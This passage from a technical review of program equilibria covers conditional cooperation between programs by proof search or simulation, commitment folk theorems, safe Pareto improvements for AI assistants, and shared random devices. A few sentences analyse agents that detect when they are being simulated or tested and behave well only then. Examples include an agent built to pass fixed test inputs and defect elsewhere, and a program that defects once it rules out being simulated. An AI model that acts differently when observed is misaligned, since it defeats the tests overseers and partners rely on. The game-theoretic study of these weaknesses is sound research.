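3. Suppose S has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so one can also prove that S has a proof. Combining this with S itself gives a proof that both programs cooperate, and by step 1 they then do. So if S has a proof, both programs cooperate. This is exactly what S states, so the reasoning in this step is a proof of S.
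4. S therefore has a proof, and it follows from S that both programs cooperate. The whole argument is finite, so the programs can find it.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extended earlier results on unbounded proof search to programs that can only search for proofs up to a length k. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that its partner will cooperate. If k is too small, neither program finds such a proof and both defect.

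DUPOC cannot be exploited, because it cooperates only after proving that its partner will too, and a sound proof system proves only true statements. Its partner doesn't need to be identical to it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) showed that FairBot, a program of this kind, cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and even with some that use a different formal system. The same paper describes PrudentBot, which cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against a program that always cooperates.

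CUPOD, the mirror image of DUPOC, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its partner will defect. Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, even though it looks more generous than DUPOC. The argument is the same as for two copies of DUPOC, with the actions swapped. Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues settled the question for a specific proof system, with a computer-checked proof, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and every proof into another of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. Since no partner can exploit DUPOC, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

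Proof search has two practical problems. Trying every string in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof, although a program could try likely proofs first. The harder problem is that the partner's cooperation must be easy to verify. If the partner's code is too convoluted, DUPOC finds no proof and defects, even if the partner would have cooperated. Neural networks are an extreme case because their behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, doubt that independently trained networks could understand each other's commitments unless their developers deliberately coordinated.

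### Simulating the partner

A program can also find out what its partner will do by running the partner's program. But if both programs do this every time and copy the result, each keeps simulating the other and neither finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its partner playing against it and copies the partner's action.

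Suppose two copies of the program, A and B, meet and ε is 0.05. A will probably simulate B, which will probably simulate A, and so on. Each program in the chain has a 5% chance of cooperating without running a simulation, so the chain ends after 20 levels on average. The last program cooperates and each one above it copies that move, so A always cooperates. B does too, for the same reason.

Now suppose B submits a program that cooperates with probability p against A's. A's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, and B's average payoff is

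−2 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p

B's expected payoff rises with p when ε is below one half, so B does best by always cooperating. With ε = 0.05, a program that always defects averages −1.9, compared with −1 for one that always cooperates. Oesterheld compares the method to tit-for-tat, with the simulation taking the place of the previous round.

Simulation is less brittle than comparing code because, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer observe in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, it treats programs that behave the same way alike, even if their code differs. It can also work on a neural network that nobody can interpret, if the partner can run a copy. But a smaller ε means longer chains, and each level may take a lot of compute if the agent is large. With more than two players, each program has to simulate several others, and the simulations can multiply faster than they end unless the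 programs share a source of randomness. The method also fails if an agent can tell that it is being simulated, because it can then cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

Sometimes only one side can simulate the other. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who is deciding whether to let a company's AI manage her savings of $100,000. If the company is honest, each side gains $25,000. If it cheats, it takes $150,000 and Alice loses all her savings. Without simulation, Alice declines. If she can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI, there is a second equilibrium, in which she simulates it five times out of six and otherwise trusts the company blindly, while the company cheats 7% of the time. On average, Alice then gains $16,250 and the company $25,000. But the equilibrium in which Alice declines still exists,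 and in some other games the option to simulate leaves both players worse off.

### How much conditional commitments can achieve

Tennenholtz extended the code comparison to every finite game. The players choose a target, which assigns each of them an action or a randomised choice of action. Everyone submits the same program, which contains the target and a list of punishments. If all the programs match, each plays its part of the target. If one player's program differs, the others choose the actions that hold that player to its minimax payoff. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem showing that program equilibria can produce any payoffs that the players could reach by randomising independently, as long as each player gets at least its minimax payoff. The folk theorems for repeated games rely on similar threats, but here the game is played only once.

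The restriction to independent randomising can be costly, as one of the games in Kalai and colleagues' paper illustrates.

| | 2 fights | 2 relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **1 fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **1 relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each player's minimax payoff is 2. If the players randomise independently, the best equal result is 3.125 each, which they get when each fights with probability 5/8. If a single draw decides who fights and who relinquishes, each averages 5. A shared draw without commitments wouldn't help, because fighting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

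The commitment folk theorem of Kalai and colleagues closes this gap. For any finite two-player game, they construct one set of commitment devices whose equilibria cover every feasible payoff combination that gives both players at least their minimax payoffs, including those that need a joint draw. Each player submits a description of a lottery over outcomes, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the descriptions match, the devices add the two numbers, drop any whole part, and use the result to draw the outcome. If player 1 submits 0.7 and player 2 0.6, the result is 0.3. With an even lottery, the devices could let player 1 fight for any result below 0.5 and player 2 fight otherwise. If one player picks its number uniformly at random, the other can't bias the draw. If the descriptions differ, each device plays its player's fallback action, chosen to hold the other player to its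 minimax payoff. Either player may also decline to commit.

In equilibrium, both players must submit the same description, and there are infinitely many possible descriptions. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a real estate office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They expect that talking beforehand would usually be enough for the players to coordinate. This is less plausible when each party prefers a different contract, as in the uneven concert game.

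These theorems also assume that each program can read the partner's real code. Duclaux and colleagues studied what happens when it observes less. They call a deviation undetectable if a player can make its program take any action without changing what the partner observes. If both players can do this, equilibria in which players don't randomise over programs produce only the equilibrium outcomes of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. Suppose firm B may test A's agent on a fixed set of inputs. A can submit an agent that cooperates on those inputs and defects on all others, so the tests deter A only if its agent can't distinguish them from the real game. Agents that keep learning are also a problem, because even their full code doesn't determine what they will do after new experiences.

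### Private information

Players often know things that their partners don't, such as their own costs or strength. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) extends the commitment folk theorem to games with this kind of private information. The payoffs must also be "incentive compatible", meaning that no player would gain by lying about what it knows.

DiGiovanni and Clifton show what this excludes with an example about war. Country 1 offers to divide a territory worth 1, and if country 2 rejects the offer, they fight. Country 2 knows whether its army is strong or weak, but country 1 does not. Suppose war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and country 2 would win with probability 0.8 if strong and 0.2 if weak. Suppose also that country 1 thinks its rival has a 20% chance of being strong. A strong country 2 then expects 0.7 from fighting, and a weak one expects 0.1.

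If country 1 offers 0.7, it avoids war for certain and keeps 0.3. If it offers 0.1, a weak rival accepts and a strong one fights, so country 1 averages 0.74. It therefore makes the low offer and risks a war that would leave the two sides with 0.2 less in total. Committing to give 0.7 to any rival that says it is strong wouldn't help, because a weak rival would also claim to be strong. Country 1 would then keep only 0.3, less than the 0.58 it would average by always fighting.

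In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover the location of a weak point, which country 1 could then attack. A strong country 2 may therefore prefer to keep the inspectors out and fight.

DiGiovanni and Clifton make disclosure conditional as well. Country 2's device reveals its information only if country 1's device will offer the agreed division and leave the weak point alone. If a player submits a different device, the others punish that player and disclose nothing to it. With the numbers above, a strong country 2 would get 0.7 and a weak one 0.1. Country 1 would average 0.78, and there would be no war. A weak country 2 couldn't pretend to be strong because the disclosure has to be true. Their folk theorem drops Forges's requirement of incentive compatibility, so it allows efficient outcomes that commitment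 alone cannot reach.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also built a program that does this by simulation. No player can gain more than u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1) by deviating from it, where u is the highest payoff in the game. With ε = 0.01, this is about 2% of u. In practice, showing a partner the source code may reveal the private information at once, so they suggest keeping the strategy code separate from the code that holds the information. Alternatively, copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything forbidden.

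### Racing to commit

Commitments can support demands as well as cooperation. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) describes two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their principals. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, and slot 2 is worth the reverse. Slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, both principals get 0.

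If the first assistant visibly commits to slot 1 before the second acts, the second gets 1 by giving in and 0 by refusing, so it gives in. Each side therefore has a reason to commit early, perhaps before it has thought carefully or learned what the other has done. If both rush, they may commit to incompatible demands.

Being able to read code doesn't remove this danger. Suppose the first principal believes that the second will probably submit a program that chooses slot 1 if its partner's code is "always slot 1" and slot 2 otherwise, but might instead submit "always slot 2". The first principal can get 1 against either program by accepting slot 2. If it submits "always slot 1", it gets 3 against the flexible program and 0 against the fixed one, so this is the better choice if it puts the chance of the flexible program above one third. If the second principal reasons in the same way, both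 submit fixed demands and get nothing, even though each chose sensibly given its beliefs.

Transparency can make it more profitable to stick to a fixed demand, because a partner that can predict the demand has a reason to yield to it. Kovařík and colleagues found that if simulation is subsidised, so that one player always simulates the other, the simulated player in effect moves first. In one of their games, the simulating player would do better if it could not simulate.

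The folk theorems don't help the players choose among equilibria. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) consider an agreement to settle a game of Chicken with a fair coin. If each player expects the other to swerve, neither regards the coin as an improvement. Asking the players what they expect may not help, because here too they have a reason to misreport their beliefs.

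### Committing to renegotiate

Players can adopt a safe Pareto improvement without agreeing on what would otherwise happen. It changes how they or their agents behave so that, whatever the original outcome would have been, nobody does worse and in at least one case somebody does better. DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two parties who would go to war over a territory. They could instead instruct their delegates to hold a lottery in which each party's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Each party keeps the same expected territory, and both avoid the losses from fighting.

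In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's version, the players first write down symbolic moves, or "tokens", and commit to real actions and payments that depend on them. Their example is a game of Chicken in which player 2 has an extra action, conceding, that gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never choose it in ordinary play, because swerving is always better, but the players can use it to carry out their agreement. The payoffs before and after are:

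| Moves of players 1 and 2 | Original game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the tokens are "dare" and "swerve", for instance, player 1 really dares, player 2 really concedes, and player 1 gives player 2 three of its eight points. Every payoff in the token game is half the original plus 2.5. In both games, a player does better by daring only if it thinks the other will swerve with probability above 5/6. The milder crash in the token game doesn't lower this threshold, because the other payoffs have changed in proportion.

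The two games have the same strategic structure, so *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explicitly assumes that the players will play them in the same way. This assumption would fail if, for example, people reacted to the size of a loss as well as to how the payoffs compare. If it holds, someone can rank two games without predicting the equilibrium of either. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies this idea to an outsider who must decide which game two friends will play.

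DiGiovanni and colleagues build safe Pareto improvements out of programs that renegotiate. Each program contains a default program, such as "always slot 1", and computes what would happen if both sides used their defaults. If the result would be wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they keep to their defaults. In the meeting example, the assistants could replace a clash between slots 1 and 2 with slot 3, so that each principal gets 1 instead of 0. A principal loses nothing by adding renegotiation to its program if it is certain that its partner won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

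The players might still disagree about which improvement to make. One could propose slot 1 and the other slot 2, which would recreate the original dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes, and this set can depend on the partner's program. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both players.

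Their 2025 theorem shows how much the players can secure in this way. An outcome is efficient if no alternative would make one player better off without harming another. Under the paper's assumptions, each player is willing to renegotiate at least as far as what the paper calls the Pareto meet minimum, where each player gets the lowest payoff they would receive in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, the efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and lotteries between them. Each principal's lowest payoff among these is 1, so each is guaranteed 1, although tossing a coin between slots 1 and 2 would give each an average of 2.

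The guarantee stops there because also accepting the coin toss could be risky for the first principal. It would give the second principal a reason to stop accepting slot 1, the first principal's favourite. Accepting slot 3 doesn't create this incentive, because the second principal gets a payoff of 1 from either slot.

The theorem assumes that the players can read each other's programs and are certain that accepting these modest improvements won't make their partner bargain harder. Even then, the guarantee may be small. If two parties are dividing a fixed sum, giving everything to one of them is efficient, so the lowest efficient payoff for each is zero. The guarantee then protects them from a destructive conflict that would leave them below zero, but either of them could still get none of the money.

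## What a shared random device makes possible

In the meeting example, a coin toss between slots 1 and 2 gives each principal an average of 2 only if both assistants act on the same toss. If each tosses its own coin, they choose different slots half the time and the average falls to 1. Agents can use a shared random device to split gains fairly in this way, to break ties, or to coordinate against an opponent who must not be able to predict them.

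### Correlated equilibrium

Suppose two players each choose X or Y and want to match, but player 1 prefers X and player 2 prefers Y.

| | 2 chooses X | 2 chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **1 chooses X** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **1 chooses Y** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The players are in equilibrium if both choose X or if both choose Y, but each of these outcomes favours one player. In the only equilibrium that treats them alike, each picks its own favourite with probability 2/3. Player 1 then expects 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 from X and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 from Y, so it has no reason to prefer either, and the same holds for player 2. They match only 4/9 of the time and average 2/3 each, which is less than the 1 that either would get if both chose the other player's favourite.

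If both players see the same fair coin, they can choose X on heads and Y on tails, and each averages 1.5. They need no contract, because once the coin lands heads, player 2 expects player 1 to choose X, so it gets 1 by following the coin and 0 by ignoring it.

The economist Robert Aumann introduced the general concept, correlated equilibrium, in 1974. A device draws a combination of actions from a probability distribution p that everyone knows, and tells each player only its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying while the others obey. For every player i, every action aᵢ that the device might recommend and every alternative aᵢ′, this requires

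Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0

where a₋ᵢ stands for the other players' actions, the sum runs over all their possible combinations, and uᵢ is player i's payoff.

Private recommendations can achieve higher payoffs than a public coin. In one version of Chicken, each player gets 6 if both swerve and 0 if both dare, while a lone darer gets 7 and its partner gets 2. A device picks one of the three outcomes in which at least one player swerves, each with equal probability, and privately tells each player its own move. A player told to swerve knows that its partner is equally likely to swerve or dare, so it expects 4 from swerving and 3.5 from daring. A player told to dare knows that its partner will swerve, so it gets 7 from daring and would get 6 from swerving. Both therefore follow their recommendations, and each averages 5. A public coin toss gives both players the same information,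 so they must play a Nash equilibrium whatever the result. Their best equal expected payoff is then about 4.67.

No such device can rescue the Prisoner's Dilemma on its own, because an agent told to cooperate would still gain by disobeying.

### Splitting gains fairly

Unlike a coin, a device that recommends actions has to suit the particular game. *Multi-Agent Learning for Resource Allocation Problems* (Cigler, 2013) describes the usual arrangement as a "smart" device directing "stupid" agents, and instead uses a simple device with agents that learn. Several agents compete for resources that each serve one agent at a time, such as radio channels. At the start of each time slot, all the agents see the same random whole number between 1 and K. The number has no built-in meaning, but the agents learn a separate allocation for each value.

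If K is 1, the agents that first win a resource keep it in every slot. With more values, an agent that loses under one value may win under another, so the allocation becomes fairer as K grows. Cigler proved that the agents reach an efficient allocation in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

This result assumes that everyone follows the learning rule. A selfish agent could claim the same resource in every slot until the others gave up. Cigler compared two conventions for selfish agents. Under the "bourgeois" convention, agents keep whatever they win first, and competition to win first can consume so much that the ratio of the best possible total payoff to the actual total has no upper limit. Under the "market" convention, agents pay to use resources and take turns according to the shared number. This reduces the conflict because an agent has less to gain from any one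 win.

Agents may also need a shared device to carry out what they have learned. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a reinforcement learning algorithm for games in which each player sees the state and its own actions and rewards, but not the other players' actions or rewards. The algorithm repeatedly replays a joint policy picked at random from earlier rounds, and its final output is picked the same way. The players must all pick the same round, which shared randomness lets them do without exchanging messages.

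The result approximates a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains by deciding, before hearing the device's recommendation, to ignore it. A faster version also needs a few very small messages. Halving the error takes about sixteen times as much play in the original version and about four times as much in the faster one.

Patient players who meet often can take turns on a fixed schedule instead of using a random draw. In a one-off encounter they can't take turns, so fairness between equally good claims depends on a draw or something else that both sides observe and neither controls.

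### Breaking ties

Identical agents in identical situations can fail to coordinate even if they have the same goal. In the "XOR game", two players win only if they choose different actions. If both run the same deterministic policy on the same observations, they always choose the same action and never win. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) describes a method in which each agent draws a random number at every step and broadcasts it. Each agent ignores teammates with lower numbers than its own, so the agent with the highest number acts independently and the others adapt. Agents using this method won the XOR game every time, while the deterministic methods won about half the time, no more than players acting at random. Replacing the ranking with unstructured noise, using a standard method that randomly switches off parts of the network,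 gave a win rate of 0%.

These agents started without a common coin and built one by exchanging private draws. Agents from different firms would usually already differ in some way, such as by serial number, and the rule "the lower number goes first" would break the tie without randomness. The same agent would then go first every time, which matters only if going first is an advantage.

Ties also arise when a team has learned several equally good ways to do a task. Suppose the training data show two robots passing each other sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. A central model can learn both patterns, but if each robot then picks a side using its own random numbers, they will sometimes collide. Lee, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation*, call this shortfall the "product-projection gap". They tested a variant in which all agents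 read the same random signal when they act. Each agent uses the signal to choose which pattern to follow, but still chooses its own movements based on what it observes.

*Buridan's ass in coordination games* considers players who can distinguish their options and share a goal, but see the payoffs imperfectly. Two players each get 1 if both choose X, u if both choose Y, and 0 if they differ, where u lies between 0 and 2. Each player sees only its own estimate of u, which may be wrong by up to ε in either direction. Suppose both follow the obvious rule of choosing Y if their estimate is above 1 and X otherwise. When u is exactly 1, each estimate is equally likely to fall on either side, so the players choose differently half the time. The title refers to the donkey that starves because it stands exactly halfway between two bales of hay. Leslie Lamport's *Buridan's Principle* (1984) uses the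 same donkey to explain a related problem in computing.

If the players randomise independently, no rule avoids the difficulty. Because of the noise, the overall probability that player 1 chooses Y changes gradually as u changes, which leaves three possibilities.

- If player 1 chooses Y at least half the time when u is 0, the players get at most 0.5 there, although they could have had 1.
- If player 1 chooses Y at most half the time when u is 2, they get at most 1.5 there, although they could have had 2.
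- Otherwise, the probability passes through exactly one half at some value in between. At that value the players match only half the time, whatever player 2 does.

So for at least one value of u, the players fall short of the best result by 0.5 or more, however small the noise is.

A shared random number R between 0 and 1 removes most of this loss. Each player chooses Y if R is less than

(V − 1 + √ε) / (2√ε)

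where V is that player's estimate. With ε = 0.01, this expression rises from 0 at an estimate of 0.9 to 1 at an estimate of 1.1. If the players' estimates are 0.99 and 1.01, the expression gives 0.45 and 0.55. Both choose Y if R is below 0.45, both choose X if it is 0.55 or more, and they clash only 10% of the time. Whatever u is, they fall short of the best result by at most 2√ε + ε, or 0.21 in this case, and the loss shrinks towards zero as the estimates improve.

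The standard objection is that players with beliefs about u don't need a coin. Suppose they consider every value between 0 and 2 equally likely. With ε = 0.01, the simple rule of choosing Y above 1 makes them clash in only about one game in 300. Using the shared number doesn't lower this average. It in effect randomises the threshold between 0.9 and 1.1, which spreads the same number of clashes over a wider range of values of u. It also makes the players choose the slightly worse option more often.

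The essay accepts this point. Its guarantee concerns the worst value of u, so it matters mainly if an adversary sets u or if the players can't model their surroundings well. The essay compares the coin to random choices in Quicksort, which sorts a list by repeatedly splitting it around one of its items. A rule for picking that item can be tuned to the expected lists, but random picks also work on lists designed to defeat the rule. The players also can't fix R in advance and publish it, because an adversary could then set u at the threshold. *Why Be Random?* gives another reason for an ideal reasoner to randomise, which is that a random device helps an agent with limited memory, though this doesn't necessarily support sharing the device.

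### Keeping an opponent guessing

The case for shared randomness is much clearer when a team faces an opponent. *Dicey Games* (Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2026) considers a team of three players against an opponent called the Devil. All four say "Heads" or "Tails" at the same moment, and the team wins only if all four match. The Devil knows the team's strategy but can't see its random draws.

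If each team member tosses a private coin, all three say Heads 1/8 of the time and Tails 1/8 of the time, so the team wins with probability 1/8 whatever the Devil says. If all three see one common coin, they always agree and win half the time. If two share a coin and the third tosses its own, they win 1/4 of the time.

The harder case has three random numbers between 0 and 1, each visible to a different pair of players, so every player sees two of them. One natural strategy is to say Heads if the two visible numbers add up to at most 1, but this wins only 1/6 of the time. In the best strategy, a player says Heads if both its numbers are above a threshold α, and Tails otherwise. All three players say Heads if all three numbers are above α, which has probability (1 − α)³. They all say Tails if at least two numbers are at or below α, because only two players see any single number. This has probability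 3α² − 2α³.

The Devil will say whichever word the team is less likely to agree on, so the team does best by making the two probabilities equal. That requires α³ − 3α + 1 = 0, which gives α ≈ 0.3473 and a winning probability of about 0.2781. Pairwise sharing therefore beats 1/4 but lacks most of the benefit of a common coin.

To prove that no strategy does better, Brice and colleagues fix one of the numbers and work out how often the team would then agree on Heads and on Tails. Each possible value gives a point on a graph of these two frequencies, and the strategy's overall result is an average of the points. By Carathéodory's theorem, this average lies inside a triangle whose corners are three of the points. Some point on the triangle's edge must be at least as good for both Heads and Tails, so the team loses nothing by treating the number as if it could take only two values. Repeating this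 step for the other two numbers leaves only strategies with a single threshold per number, and a solver can search all of these. More generally, if the opponent has k actions, the team never needs to divide any random number's range into more than k intervals.

The source must stay hidden from the opponent until everyone has acted. If the Devil could see the common coin, it would say the opposite word and always win. A public lottery result would work well for splitting gains, but it is useless here if it appears before the opponent moves.

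The opponent may also be a former partner whom the group is punishing. The lower that player's minimax payoff is, the more outcomes the group can sustain. If the three players in this game were punishing the Devil for an earlier breach, they could hold its chance of winning to 1/2 with a common coin, but only to 7/8 with private coins.

### Simulating several partners

A shared random sequence can also help programs that cooperate by simulating one another. Oesterheld's program, which skips the simulation with a small probability ε, works for two players. Cooper and colleagues used a three-player game to study how to extend it to more players. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3 points, or defect, which gives 8 points to the defector alone. Player 1 can cooperate, which has no effect, or punish one of the others by transferring 3 points from that player to the other.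 Player 1's choice doesn't affect its own payoff.

If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6. If player 2 defects, the payoffs depend on how the others respond.

| Response to player 2's defection | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both others cooperate | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| Player 1 punishes player 2, player 3 cooperates | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Player 1 cooperates, player 3 defects | 0 | 8 | 8 |
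| Player 1 punishes player 2, player 3 defects | 0 | 5 | 11 |

Only the last response makes defection unprofitable, so players 1 and 3 must both react, and player 1 must know whom to punish.

If Oesterheld's program simulates both partners instead of one, the simulations multiply. With ε = 0.1, a program starts 1.8 simulations on average, those start another 3.24 in total, and so on. The process has a one in nine chance of finishing.

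Simulating one randomly chosen partner avoids the explosion. This is enough in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, because players can punish a defector by defecting against everybody. The method fails here because player 1 can't tell who defected first. If player 1 simulates player 3 and sees it defect, player 3 may be retaliating against player 2. Punishing player 3 would then give 3 points to player 2, who defected first.

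Player 1 can't deter both of the other players, whatever probabilities it uses to choose which one to simulate. Player 2 gains 5 by defecting, and player 3's retaliation reduces its payoff by at most 3, so to deter it, player 1's punishments must take at least another 2 on average. Each punishment takes 3 from player 2 if player 1 simulated player 2, but gives it 3 if player 1 simulated player 3 and saw it retaliating. The chance of simulating player 2 must therefore exceed the chance of simulating player 3 by at least two thirds. Deterring player 3 requires the reverse, and both conditions can't hold at once.

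### Reading the depth from a shared sequence

Cooper and colleagues propose a solution in which every program receives the same endless sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. A program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and this count, T, is its simulation depth. If T is 0, the program acts immediately. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, including itself, at every smaller depth. It controls their depth by removing numbers from the front of the sequence it passes to them.

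Suppose ε = 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.52, 0.83, 0.31, 0.04. The first number below 0.1 is the fourth, so T = 3, and each program reconstructs three earlier "rounds" before it acts.

| Round | Sequence the programs receive | Depth | History they take into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (simulated) | 0.04, … | 0 | None |
| 2 (simulated) | 0.31, 0.04, … | 1 | Round 1 |
| 3 (simulated) | 0.83, 0.31, 0.04, … | 2 | Rounds 1 and 2 |
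| Real game | 0.52, 0.83, 0.31, 0.04, … | 3 | Rounds 1 to 3 |

The players play only one real game, but their programs behave as if they had played a repeated game with a 10% chance of ending after each round. A simulated program has no way to detect that it is being simulated, because a shortened random sequence looks like any other random sequence. Its position is like that of a player in a repeated game who doesn't know whether the current round is the last.

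The programs can now use ordinary strategies for repeated games. All three players cooperate until somebody defects. Then players 2 and 3 defect, and player 1 punishes whoever defected first. If player 2 submits a program that always defects, it gets 11 when T is 0, which happens 10% of the time. Otherwise, the partners have seen it defect in an earlier round, so it gets 5. It averages 5.6, less than the 6 it would get by cooperating. The deterrent works as long as ε is below 1/6.

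The process always ends because each simulation has a smaller depth than the program that started it, and a program at depth 0 starts none. The count is finite with probability 1, since a number below ε eventually appears. If the programs use different values of ε, the same argument works with the smallest.

Running time grows quickly with T unless programs store their simulation results. With three programs and T = 3, each program sets off 63 simulations, and with T = 9, the average depth for ε = 0.1, it sets off 262,143. Almost all of these are repeats, because each round has only three distinct simulations. A program that stores its results therefore needs 9 simulations for T = 3 and 27 for T = 9. Without storage, the expected running time is infinite, even though the process is certain to finish.

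If a program uses private random numbers, its real action might differ from its simulated one, which could make the scheme fail. So when a simulated program uses its private numbers, the others record a special marker instead of its action, and they can punish the program as if it had defected.

Cooper and colleagues proved a folk theorem for these programs with any number of players. With a shared sequence, the programs can sustain any payoff combination that the players could reach with a joint random draw, provided that each player gets more than its minimax payoff. Here, a player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff that the other players can hold it to when they randomise independently.

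### What simulation can't do with private randomness

Cooper and colleagues also tested what happens if each program reads its depth from a private sequence. The programs still halt, and they can still sustain cooperation in the three-player game above. If player 2 defects with probability q, each partner detects it with probability at least q(1 − ε). The partners may detect it on different occasions, but their punishments don't have to coincide, because each player's payoff in this game is a sum of separate contributions from the three actions. Cooperation in this game, where the earlier programs fail, therefore doesn't require shared randomness.

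Simulating a partner more than once can solve some other problems. In one two-player game, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, who receives double and can keep all $6 or return $4. If player 1 simulates player 2 once and sends the money only if the simulation returns $4, player 2 can raise its average from $2 to $2.25 by keeping all $6 with probability 1/4. If player 1 runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both return $4, player 2 can no longer raise its average by sometimes keeping everything.

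The limit appears in a game where punishers must act together. Three pirates have 30 gold pieces, and each can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer.

| What the pirates do | Gold received |
|---|---|
| All cooperate | 10 each |
| One hires a lawyer, the others cooperate | 9 for the one who hires, 10 for each of the others |
| Somebody defects and at most one hires a lawyer | 14 each for the first two defectors in numerical order, 0 for everyone else |
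| At least two hire a lawyer | 9 each |

With a shared sequence, the two honest pirates are at the same depth, so they notice a defection together and both hire lawyers. If their sequences are private, one may notice a defection that the other misses, and a single lawyer is no help. Suppose pirate 1 defects three quarters of the time and each of the others independently hires a lawyer three quarters of the time. Both hire lawyers in only 9/16 of cases, and pirate 1 averages 10.75, more than it would get by cooperating.

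Cooper and colleagues proved that no simulating program can close this gap, whatever probabilities it uses for its depth. Each program draws its depth independently of the others and can react only to deviations at smaller depths than its own. If the three programs always cooperate with one another, one of the pirates can gain by changing its program.

1. Let t be the largest depth that pirate 1 reaches at least three quarters of the time. Pirate 1 switches to a program that defects whenever its depth is t or more.
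2. The others can't deter this by defecting themselves. Even if they always did so, pirate 1 would average at least 3/4 × 14 = 10.5. They have to use lawyers.
3. Pirate 2 can react only at depth t + 1 or more. Let p be the probability that pirate 1 defects and s the probability that pirate 2 reacts. Even if pirate 3 always hires a lawyer, pirate 1 gets 9s + (1 − s)(10 + 4p). For this to be no more than 10 when p is at least 3/4, s must be at least 3/4.
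4. Pirate 2 therefore reaches depth t + 1 at least three quarters of the time. If it defects at those depths, the same reasoning requires pirate 1 to reach depth t + 2 at least three quarters of the time. But t was the largest depth that pirate 1 reaches that often, which is a contradiction.

The theorem covers programs that use their partners' code only by running it and that don't punish a partner by never finishing. For these programs, private randomness can't achieve every outcome in Tennenholtz's folk theorem. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the programs could produce the shared sequence without an outside service, by combining random seeds that each principal puts in its program. A finite seed implies a maximum simulation depth, and a program that detected this depth could defect safely because it could rule out being in a simulation. They expect this to become very hard to exploit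 as the seeds get longer.

Programs that compare source code don't have the pirates' problem. If pirate 1 submits a different program from the agreed one, both partners detect the mismatch with certainty and hire lawyers. Pirate 1 then gets 9 instead of 10, so full cooperation is an equilibrium without shared randomness. The same is true of every other outcome in Tennenholtz's folk theorem. The pirates need shared randomness only if they also want their programs to tolerate partners whose code is written differently. Source-comparing programs still need a shared random draw for outcomes that independent randomising can't produce, as in the game of fighting and relinquishing.

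## How parties can produce randomness that none of them controls

If the first principal in the meeting example could steer the coin toss, it would get slot 1 every time. If a program could predict the random sequence that simulating programs read, it could recognise the real game and defect only there. A shared random device must therefore meet several conditions. Every party must see the same value. It must be impossible to know the value before the parties have settled what each result will mean, or to make one result more likely. The value must arrive on time, even if a party that dislikes it stops responding. Afterwards, anyone who relied on it must be able to check that it came from the agreed procedure.

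### Adding two bits

The game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler described the jointly controlled lottery, which *Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-sum Games* (2021) defines as a public randomisation device that the players generate themselves to coordinate. In the simplest version, A and B each pick 0 or 1 at the same moment. The result is the sum of their bits modulo 2, which is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ.

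Suppose A picks its bit with a fair coin. If B picks 0, the result equals A's bit, and if B picks 1, the result is the opposite of A's bit. Either way, the result is 1 half the time, so B cannot change the odds. The same holds for A if B tosses a fair coin. So each party needs to trust only its own coin, and neither gains by picking its bit differently. With more parties, one fair and independent bit is enough to make the result fair.

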